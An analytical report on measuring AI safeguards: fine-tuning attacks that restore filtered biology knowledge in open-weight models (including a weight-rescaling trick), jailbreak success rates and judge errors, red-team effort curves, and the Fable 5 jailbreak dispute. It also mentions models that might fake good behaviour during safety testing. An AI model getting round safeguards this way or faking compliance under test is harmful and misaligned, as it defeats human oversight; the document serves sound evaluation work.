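Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, attacked the Deep Ignorance models again and argue that filtering may have given them little or no resistance. Their method relies on the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. A language model relates words to one another by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. If an attacker multiplies the query weights by α and divides the key weights by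 α, the product stays the same:

(αq) · (k/α) = q · k

The rescaling needs no data or training and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but it changes how the model responds to fine-tuning. Under plain gradient descent, it divides the effective step size for the query weights by α² and multiplies the one for the key weights by α². With α = 8, both factors are 64.

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the models on some WMDP biology questions for 293 steps and tested them on others. The table gives averages over three runs.

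| Model | α | Accuracy on questions used in fine-tuning | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Strong filter | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the questions used in fine-tuning, but that could be memorisation. On the other questions, rescaling closed more than half of the gap and left the filtered model six points behind, although three runs are too few to be sure of the exact difference. The second row shows that a model can relearn slowly without lacking the knowledge, though no attacker would choose to slow down the unfiltered model.

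The attack was also much shorter than the original one, and the step-size calculation does not directly apply to other training methods. The experiment shows that an attack on the weights exactly as released can understate what an attacker could achieve, but it doesn't show that filtering is useless.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that removing all information about an answer does not guarantee slow relearning. Suppose *x* is either −1 or 1, the right answer is *x* itself, and the model's output is *ax*. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it always outputs 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. Its error is:

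L(a) = ½(a − 1)²

The slope of the error at *a* = 0 is −1, so one gradient step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, and every answer is then correct. Before that step, the model contained no information about the answer, but it was set up to learn it easily. A filtered model with a good grounding in general biology might learn virology just as easily.

### Information supplied in the prompt

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of training it into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the researchers combined it with filtering. But when they fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts,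 every defence they tested failed, including the combination.

How much this matters depends on what the user gains. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for a passage could read it themselves. They also asked for test questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a passage, but not that it can help someone carry out a difficult procedure. A safety case that relies on filtering would need a separate test for the second ability.

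Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart, and more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

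### A developer's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before releasing it in August 2025. The simulated attacker had specialist skills, OpenAI's own training methods and a computing budget of at least $1 million, about 20,000 times the estimated cost of one attack on the Deep Ignorance models. The researchers trained one version of the model to stop refusing requests, use a web browser and solve biology problems, and a separate version on hacking exercises.

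The biology version did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about as well as o3 on average in outside tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The hacking version barely improved. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test.

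This experiment tested the whole model, so it provides much less evidence about the filter. OpenAI had removed hazardous biology from the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of some other biological material, but Wallace and colleagues had no otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The closest comparison they had was o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not halved the biological data. The two models did about equally well in biology, so halving the data seems to have had little effect.

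Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little from further pretraining on biology. But they did not try the most direct attack on the filter, which would have been to add back the documents it had removed. They list this as a possible way to get a more capable model.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method under a confidentiality agreement. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. OpenAI adopted nine of its 17 recommendations, and METR judged that the company had at least partly addressed all six of the urgent ones. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for "High" biological capability in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close the model came to reaching them.

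The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the new weights, which an attacker with $50 could then fine-tune further.

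## Jailbreak red teaming as a measure of safeguards

Most people use the leading AI models through a developer's own service. They can't change the weights or switch off the classifiers, so anyone who wants forbidden help has to find a jailbreak. Developers usually report red-teaming results as an attack success rate. Some also report how much work a successful jailbreak took, which is closer to what they have to show when arguing that their safeguards are adequate.

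### What goes into an attack success rate

An attack success rate depends on the set of harmful requests, the attacker's procedure, the judge that decides whether an answer counts as harmful help, and the rule for combining several attempts at the same request. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models with four families of automated jailbreak, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most attacks, and most of the successes came from adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's answers. Three judge models voted on every apparent success. The vote could remove false positives but couldn't recover harmful answers that the first check had missed, so it could only lower the rate.

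Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare an attack success rate to a survival rate in a medical trial. Doctors use the survival rate to estimate how future patients will do, and developers use the success rate on a set of test requests to estimate how often real attackers will succeed.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make comparing two rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence means the underlying quantities are worth comparing. For example, it is not worth comparing three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one, however many patients take part. Measurement validity means each test accurately measures its own quantity. Well-cited jailbreak studies fail both conditions.

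### One attempt or a hundred

Repeated attempts make a successful jailbreak more likely, just as they do for extraction. If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

A developer could truthfully report the same model's jailbreak success rate as 1%, for a user who asks once, or 63%, for an attacker who keeps trying and can recognise a good answer.

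Nor can a reader convert one figure into the other without knowing how success varies between requests. Write p_i for the chance that a single attempt at request *i* succeeds. With *N* requests and *n* attempts at each, the expected success rate is:

rate(n) = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

A 1% success rate on a single attempt could mean that every request has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, or that one request in 100 always works and the others never do. With 100 attempts per request, the rate rises to 63% in the first case and stays at 1% in the second. Testers therefore need to publish results for each request.

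Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in Llama 2 chat models. When they made the models' answers more random, the single-attempt success rate stayed at around 20%, except at the most extreme settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose. The added randomness gave many requests a small chance of success where they previously had almost none.

Mixing the two kinds of rate can make a jailbreak look much more effective than it is. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined reported an 89% success rate for its new method and 31% for an older one. The study scored the new method on the most promising of 392 answers to each request, but scored the older method on a single answer. With 392 attempts, even a request with a 1% chance per attempt would succeed at least once 98% of the time. These figures therefore don't show whether the new method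 is better.

In another test, they sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study tried 17 jailbreaks on the same model with about 50 attempts per request. The best scored 88%, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but many of the jailbreaks seem to have done no better than plain repetition. A red team's attack budget should include at least that much repetition, because it takes no skill.

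Readers usually can't recalculate a published rate under a different rule unless the testers logged every attempt.

### The requests and the judge

In the study of 17 jailbreaks, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model. Many of these requests were harmless, such as a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering would be a clear violation for one request, borderline for seven and acceptable for two. The study's high success rates in that category are therefore weak evidence about safety. A developer writing a safety case could make the opposite mistake by choosing requests so blatant that any safeguard would catch them.

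Errors by the judge can also create a difference between two equally safe models. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is:

measured rate = tα + f(1 − α)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On one model it catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. On the other it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. A tester who knows *t* and *f* can correct for this:

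α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

For the first model, that is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, or 50%. The correction requires the tester to check a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand, separately for each model and each kind of attack, because the judge's error rates can vary with both. Earlier researchers found that judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. Some jailbreaks also provoke confused answers that judges wrongly count as successes.

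When a model is well defended, the judge's false alarms can outnumber real attack successes. If the true success rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, about ten in eleven reported successes are false. Harmful answers that the judge misses matter more for a safety case, because they make the safeguards look stronger than they are. If 520 prompts produce no reported successes, the upper limit on the true success rate is 0.57% with a judge that catches every harmful answer, and 0.76% with one that catches only 76% of them.

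Two sets of jailbreak results from 2026 cannot be compared directly because OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own tests and requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SC Media reported Anthropic's figures for automated attacks on hacking tasks, which succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. These figures do not show that Fable 5 is better defended than Astra, which failed to refuse 8.5% of requests. Anthropic's attacker had 400 turns and could go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. OpenAI counted refusals, and an answer that is not a refusal may still be useless. Each company's comparison with its own earlier model is more reliable, as long as it tested both models in the same way.

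### Measuring effort

In their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues count the hours a red team needs to get past the safeguards. A success rate alone does not show how hard the attacker worked.

Experts on the feared harm first write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. This is hard when there are many routes to the harm. One solution is to pick requests that should be especially easy to get answered, for instance because they look like legitimate work. If the red team can't get those answered, it probably can't get the harder ones answered either.

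The attacker in their example is a novice with less than $30,000. The red team should be more skilled on average than this attacker and have at least the same resources, including other AI models and any jailbreaks for sale online. To motivate the red team, the developer pays contractors a wage plus a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than their colleagues. None of them may hold shares in the company, since a shareholder could profit from a launch that a successful jailbreak would delay. The developer also runs a bug bounty, which pays participants only for the requests they get answered.

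Red-teamers can reword a request, split it up, work through the requests in any order and combine parts of several answers. They submit the result to a grader, which scores it from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). They see the score and can try again after five minutes. A real novice would have no such grader, and might waste weeks on a wrong answer. Clymer and colleagues accept this difference because it makes the test easier than the real task, so the test should understate the effort a novice would need.

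Some safeguards, such as account bans, need separate tests. Repeatedly banning red-teamers during the main test would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. Instead, the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. To set the penalty, a second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the red team could not use.

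Patching raises a similar problem. The developer in the example retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could finish the whole list of requests before the next update, but the experts judge that a novice could use only about three answers a day. The test therefore applies a patch after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

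Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer adds the penalties for bans, combines the curves to estimate how effort varies between attackers, then extends this estimate beyond the hours tested. Another model, covered in the next section, turns the effort into an estimate of risk.

### Reading an effort curve

The table gives invented results for four red-teamers with 20 requests, in whole numbers for simplicity. The developer tests bans and patching separately.

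| Red-teamer | 5 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours | 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A gets about one request answered every 20 hours, which suggests that each request needed a new jailbreak. B gets no requests answered for 20 hours and then gets almost all of them answered, which is typical of a universal jailbreak. D did not succeed in 80 hours, and its curve does not show whether more time would have helped.

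The average at 40 hours is five requests, but none of the four red-teamers scored close to that. If the harm requires ten answers, only B could have caused it. A public service may attract thousands of attackers, so the developer should plan for people like B even if most red-teamers resemble C and D.

Bans would slow B's attack. If B lost three accounts during the 40 hours and took eight hours to replace each one, getting the 17 answers would take 64 hours instead of 40. Patching might help more, because the developer would update the safeguards after B's third answer and B might have to start looking again.

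Four red-teamers are too few to support strong conclusions about quick attacks. None of them got more than one answer in the first ten hours. If each person counts as one trial, the zero-failure bound still allows for up to 53% of similar attackers getting more than one answer in that time.

### The AI Security Institute's results

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) uses a simpler measure of effort, the time one of its experts needs to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, the institute had found one in every system it tested. Under these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would.

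| Comparison | Less effort | More effort |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row is the source of the institute's best-known finding, a 40-fold rise in expert effort within six months. The improvement is real, but the two times measure different kinds of work. The expert broke the older model with a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent discovering it. The newer model required a new and complex attack. The ratio therefore measures how much more effort an attacker needed on the day of the test, not how much harder the newer safeguards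 were to break from scratch. If someone had published the new attack, the next person might have needed only minutes. The attack on the older model also worked on slightly more requests, 98% compared with 89% for the newer model.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies (2025) calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is developing better ones. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. It also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the measure does not account for whether a novice could understand and use the answer.

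The third row shows that robustness on one subject doesn't necessarily carry over to others. Companies have put particular effort into blocking biological misuse, and the same model can be 30 times as quick to break on other requests. More capable models aren't necessarily harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. Davies attributes most of the recent progress to deliberate investment in safeguards, so a developer can't assume that a new model will be as well protected as the last one.

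Automated attacks have since beaten defences that had withstood long human red teaming. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Fable 5 and its bug bounty

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with extra safeguards against its use for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company, the US government, the AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours red teaming the model before launch. None found a universal jailbreak. The model's *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

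SC Media reports that participants in a public bug bounty, which was part of the evidence, made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but no universal one. Applying the zero-failure bound to all 100,000 attempts, which would give an upper limit of 0.003% per attempt, would be a mistake because the average attempt took 36 seconds and many were probably small variations on the one before.

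Hours are a better unit of effort. If participants had a constant chance per hour of finding a universal jailbreak, 1,000 hours without one would put the average time needed at about 330 hours or more, with 95% confidence. But this assumes that one person's hour is as useful as another's. If finding the jailbreak takes a specialist 40 hours of sustained work, 200 people working five hours each won't find it, even though their time also adds up to 1,000 hours. A bounty report should therefore include how long the most persistent participants worked and how skilled they were.

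Anthropic's automated attacks had a different weakness. The company acknowledged that most of the tasks were simple, and some involved only encrypting files on a remote server. It had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the live system on more complex and realistic tasks.

### Deciding what counts as a jailbreak

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government restricted access to it because it had learned of a possible jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

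Whether the attack succeeded depends on the criterion. It got an answer that the safeguards were supposed to block, but by Anthropic's account it gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so that an attack could get slightly past them without reaching anything dangerous. The company argued that such a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Amazon report did not contradict its earlier claim, which was only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

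Anthropic used a similar criterion to dismiss examples that another researcher had shared. Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that the company found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, it reported, blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Like any single-attempt figure, this is weak evidence of how well the classifier would withstand a persistent attacker. Anthropic replies that the few responses that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

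To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic worked with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The total places the jailbreak in one of five bands, from informational to critical. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools goes straight into the lowest band.

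The scale separates trivial successes from serious ones, which a plain success rate can't do. But a jailbreak's score can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have scored highly. Today the same output would be rated informational, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

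It also matters which band a claim refers to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, which leaves open whether testers found one in the band below. The June claim was about universal jailbreaks, so the two statements don't show whether the safeguards had improved.

### What red teaming can certify

A good red-team result certifies how much effort a particular kind of attacker needed to get a particular set of requests answered on the date of the test.

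Within those limits, there is a good case for relying on red teaming. Red-teamers attack the whole system that users meet, so they can expose weaknesses in how the safeguards work together, and they don't need a theory of why the model refuses. If the red team is better than the feared attacker, its results should overestimate what that attacker could do. The testers' earlier successes also serve as a positive control. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 on more than half of its tasks, so its low success rate against Fable 5 was not simply the result of a weak attack. The AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested up to December 2025, so its failure to find a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 is more informative than the same failure by an unproven team.

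The first objection is that the effort a jailbreak takes can fall quickly. A jailbreak that took an expert weeks to find may take a novice minutes to copy, and a test before release can't show when someone will publish one. Davies expects attackers to keep improving, as his own team has whenever defenders made progress. Companies also change the safeguards in response to what red teams find. In joint work on biological misuse with OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Security Institute found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Fixing them makes the system safer, but the developer then has to test it again. OpenAI retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which shows whether the old vulnerabilities are fixed, and also runs new automated attacks, which are needed to find any new ones.

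Effort is also a poor measure for harms that need only two or three answers, because an attacker may finish before the developer's first patch. Clymer and colleagues designed their evaluation for attacks that need many answers over days or weeks, which gives the developer time to notice a new jailbreak and respond.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red teaming usually stops as soon as harmful content appears, and rarely shows whether a person could act on the content or how well that person would have done with only a search engine and ordinary software. They propose experiments that compare people working with the model, people working without it, and the model working alone. Anthropic made a limited version of this comparison when it checked whether other models could match the output in the Amazon report, but only after the government had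 acted. A developer could include the comparison in the original test by giving some participants the same tasks without the model.

These objections apply most strongly to a single test before release. Under the procedure of Clymer and colleagues, the red team keeps working after launch, searches for jailbreaks that other people have published or put up for sale, and updates its estimate of the effort required. If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the agreed limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. The month is a placeholder, and the right period depends on how quickly an attacker could do serious harm with a working jailbreak. Anthropic considers it likely that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks, so a developer in its position needs a plan for responding to them.

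## Writing a safety-case claim that the tests can support

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* separates deciding what to measure from deciding what level is acceptable for a given risk, and a safety case has to justify both decisions. For example, if a red team reports that its quickest member took 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, the developer can't decide from that number alone whether to release the model.

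A test directly supports only a claim that closely describes its result, such as "these red-teamers got none of these 20 requests answered in 80 hours". To conclude that "novices will not get this help", the developer must also show that novices are no better at jailbreaking than the red team and that the 20 requests resemble what novices would ask. Concluding that "the model adds little risk" requires further premises about what novices could do with the answers. The test supports none of these premises, so each needs its own evidence, and overclaims usually come from leaving some of them out.

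| Test | What a failed attack supports | What it is often wrongly cited for | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference on an unlearned model | The model responds to these records much as a retrained model would | The model has lost the knowledge in them | Retrained models, and the attack's success rate before unlearning |
| Canaries planted before filtering | Few of the marked documents reached the model | The model knows nothing about the subject | Canaries in documents that the filter should keep |
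| Extraction | Users are unlikely to get these passages word for word in this many samples | The model can't explain what the passages say | Passages that the original model completes, and a retrained baseline |
| Retraining on some facts and testing others | The weights contain little recoverable information about facts of this kind | The model lacks practical skills | The original model and a never-trained model, both after the same retraining |
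| Fine-tuning a filtered model | This budget does not restore the tested knowledge | Nobody can restore it | The unfiltered model after the same fine-tuning |
| Jailbreak red teaming | Attackers no better than the red team need at least this much effort | The model lacks the knowledge, or nobody can break the safeguards | A comparable system that the same team has broken |

The table omits membership inference on single pretraining documents because the failure of that attack is evidence of almost nothing. A developer also cannot establish a claim in the third column by passing several of the tests, since a model that matches a retrained baseline and outputs no memorized text may still contain knowledge of the subject from other sources.

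### A form for a bounded claim

Kaur proposes a template that developers would fill in for each type of harm before citing a clean result in a safety case. They would record the threat, the attack procedure, what counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and harmful results, and the attack's success rates on flawed and sound models. They would then state the strongest claim that these numbers support.

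A test of any size that finds no harmful responses supports an upper limit on the harm rate. A stronger claim is that a model with the suspected harm rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. This requires 299 independent prompts if the suspected rate is 1%, and 29,956 if it is 0.01%. A developer who tests 520 such prompts and finds no harmful responses can therefore make the stronger claim for the 1% rate, but only the weaker one for the 0.01% rate. If a harm is too rare for any feasible test, Kaur wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

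The template does not include an expiry date for the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case state how long it is valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The reviewers' reason is that developers are trying to build many of the abilities that such a case relies on the model lacking.

Together these requirements suggest a form with six parts. The table fills it in for an invented claim about copyrighted text.

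| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Data or capability | Word-for-word reproduction of 500 listed passages, 50 tokens each |
| Attacker | Someone using the public service, with no access to the weights |
| Access and budget | The opening of each passage as the prompt, and 1,000 samples per passage at the service's normal settings |
| Measured outcome | At most a 0.5% chance of reproducing even one passage, calculated from the model's probabilities |
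| Date | The model version in service on 1 December 2026 |
| What would void it | Further training, new sampling settings, release of the weights, or a report of any prompt that extracts a passage |

The 0.5% corresponds to a chance of at most one in 100 million per sample. If the developer had written only that the model "does not reproduce copyrighted text", readers could not tell whether a successful extraction with a different prompt refuted the claim.

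### The claim tree of Clymer and colleagues

Clymer and colleagues show how bounded results can support a claim about risk. Their example safety case for an AI assistant is a tree in which each claim rests on the ones indented beneath it. In shortened form:

- The assistant does not raise expected harm from a class of risks above a threshold.
  - It could do so only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
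  - Along that route, the added risk stays below the threshold while the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its procedures.
    - The developer corrects the deployment within one month of seeing risk rise towards the threshold.
    - The evaluations give an upper limit on the risk one month ahead.
      - The main red-team test does not overstate how well the safeguards work.
      - Nor do the separate tests of measures such as account bans.
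      - The uplift model, which turns effort into risk, does not understate the risk.
      - It also covers the case in which the safeguards suddenly stop working.
    - That upper limit is currently below the threshold.
  - The safeguards stay in place.

The argument depends on the tests being conservative, meaning that they err by overestimating the risk. Whether the main red-team test is conservative depends on four premises.

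One assumption is that the test requests represent what a novice would ask for. The developer keeps these requests from the team that builds the safeguards, so that nobody can tailor the safeguards to them. The real requests may be too dangerous to show to a red team, so the developer may have to use requests on a milder subject. It then needs evidence that the safeguards protect the dangerous subject as thoroughly as the milder one.

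The tested safeguards must also be no stronger than the deployed ones. The example is less conservative on this point than it looks, because the extra patching during the test is fair only if a novice can use no more than about three answers a day, as Clymer and colleagues assume. If a novice could use ten, the tested safeguards would be stronger than the deployed ones and the premise would fail.

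The red-teamers must be more capable on average than novices, at least as well resourced, and properly motivated. The hiring and pay rules in the previous section are evidence for this. The developer also avoids training its safeguards on the red team's attempts, except through ordinary patching, because the safeguards might otherwise become good at stopping only these people.

The last premise is that the model behaves in the test as it does in use. The evidence for this is a 2025 judgement that models didn't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That judgement has held up less well since then than the rest of the argument.

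Clymer and colleagues warn against making every premise as cautious as possible, because the evaluation would then keep raising false alarms and burden companies for no reason.

### Turning effort into risk

The red team measures hours, while the top-level claim is about harm. The uplift model connects them by comparing expected harm with and without the assistant. Let *a* be the number of serious attempts to cause the harm each year and *D* the damage from a successful one. Attackers differ in how long they will keep trying, and f(t) describes how that time *t* is distributed. Then:

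uplift = aD ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

Here p_post(t) is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds with the safeguarded assistant, and p_none(t) is the chance without any assistant.

The red-team results enter through p_post. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded assistant would make *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take r/Q days. Let E(r) be the extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. If p_pre is the chance of success with the unguarded assistant, then:

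p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The attacker makes the same progress as before but takes longer, and more attackers give up before they succeed.

In the invented example below, an attacker must spend two extra days jailbreaking the safeguarded assistant for each day's worth of help. Spending 90 days with it therefore gets an attacker as far as spending 30 days with the unguarded one. Another assumption is that nobody succeeds in under two weeks.

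| Days before giving up | Share of attackers | Success with no assistant | With the unguarded assistant | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 | 15% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 270 | 5% | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.175% | 2% | 0.35% |

With 20 attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the expected annual damage is $35 million without the assistant, $400 million with the assistant but no safeguards, and $70 million with the assistant and its safeguards. The uplift is therefore $365 million without safeguards and $35 million with them. If the threshold were $50 million, the developer could release the assistant only with its safeguards.

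The red team measured only E(r). The other inputs come from capability tests and expert judgement, and they can matter just as much. With 40 attempts a year, the uplift with the same safeguards would be $70 million, which is over the threshold, and nobody has good data on how many people would try.

Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They admit that some of its six assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. For instance, the model assumes that the number of attempts is fixed, but an assistant that makes success more likely might also lead more people to try. It also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. The developer may not need the model in clear-cut cases. If jailbreaking takes more time than the answers would save, experts can judge that attackers have little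 reason to use the assistant.

### Retesting and correcting within a month

The developer in the example releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. After release, the developer keeps testing and has a month to correct the deployment if an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold.

Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden release of a universal jailbreak to check whether a month is quick enough. In the simulation, attempts begin at random times, and attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the pace possible without safeguards. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attempts at this kind of harm are slow.

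The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the one month starts when the developer recognises the danger. The developer therefore has about two months to notice the danger, and might not if attackers keep the jailbreak private. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak attracts no additional attackers, which seems unlikely if it is widely publicised.

Red-teamers who repeat the tests for months will meet requests they have already answered, so they no longer experience the task as a novice would. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving every red-teamer the correct answers beforehand but forbidding them to paste the answers into the prompt. This makes the task easier for red-teamers than for real attackers, so any error overstates the risk.

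### A filtered open-weight model

Suppose a developer wants to release the weights of a model like the most strictly filtered one in *Deep Ignorance*, with the same test results. A careless safety case might conclude:

> We removed dangerous biology from the training data, and extensive fine-tuning did not bring it back. The model therefore cannot help anyone make a biological weapon.

The model answered biology questions at chance level when it could not see the options, and it resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers. The argument needs at least three more premises to get from this evidence to the conclusion.

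The developer assumes that the model's answers to the questions show whether it could help cause real harm. The questions test separate facts, but making a weapon also takes practical skill. A model that fails them might still help someone troubleshoot an ordinary laboratory procedure, because the filter leaves general biology in place. Experts could defend the assumption by arguing that nobody can give useful help without knowing the tested facts, but an experiment in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model would be better evidence.

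It also assumes that attackers will stay within the tested budget. By the estimates in the previous sections, one of these fine-tuning runs cost between $50 and $170, whereas OpenAI's simulated attacker had at least $1 million. A single well-funded attacker who restored the knowledge could publish the new weights, and E(r) in the uplift model would then fall almost to zero for everyone else. The developer cannot patch or recall weights already downloaded, so it has no equivalent of the one-month correction. The premise has to hold for as long as people use the model, including against attacks not yet invented.

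Finally, the developer assumes that a model given documents in its prompt helps a user little more than the documents alone would. The *Deep Ignorance* tests used short abstracts, which a user could read without the model. The assumption is weaker for a long technical paper that a novice can't follow without help. To test it, the developer could give two groups of novices the same papers and only one group the model.

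A bounded version would read:

> In 2025, we fine-tuned this model four times on 305 million tokens of public biology papers, using standard methods. None of the runs raised its accuracy on our biology questions to that of an otherwise identical unfiltered model. We did not test larger budgets, other training methods or practical laboratory skills. The model can use relevant documents supplied in the prompt. This claim lapses if anyone closes more than half of that accuracy gap with a similar or smaller budget.

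Rosati and colleagues' 2026 attack, which rescaled the weights before fine-tuning, would have met the condition in the last sentence. The attack trained on test questions rather than papers, so the original result remains a valid record of what the developer did. But the developer could no longer cite that result as a current claim about attackers with that budget.

The bounded claim alone does not justify a release. The developer could argue that the model gives attackers little beyond what existing open-weight models offer, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss-120b. It could also point out that the alternatives to filtering are weaker. In a report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe careful selection of training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". That ranks filtering above other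 safeguards for open weights but does not show that it is strong enough. They also call for worst-case tests before release, including deliberately retraining the model for harm.

### Tests that share a blind spot

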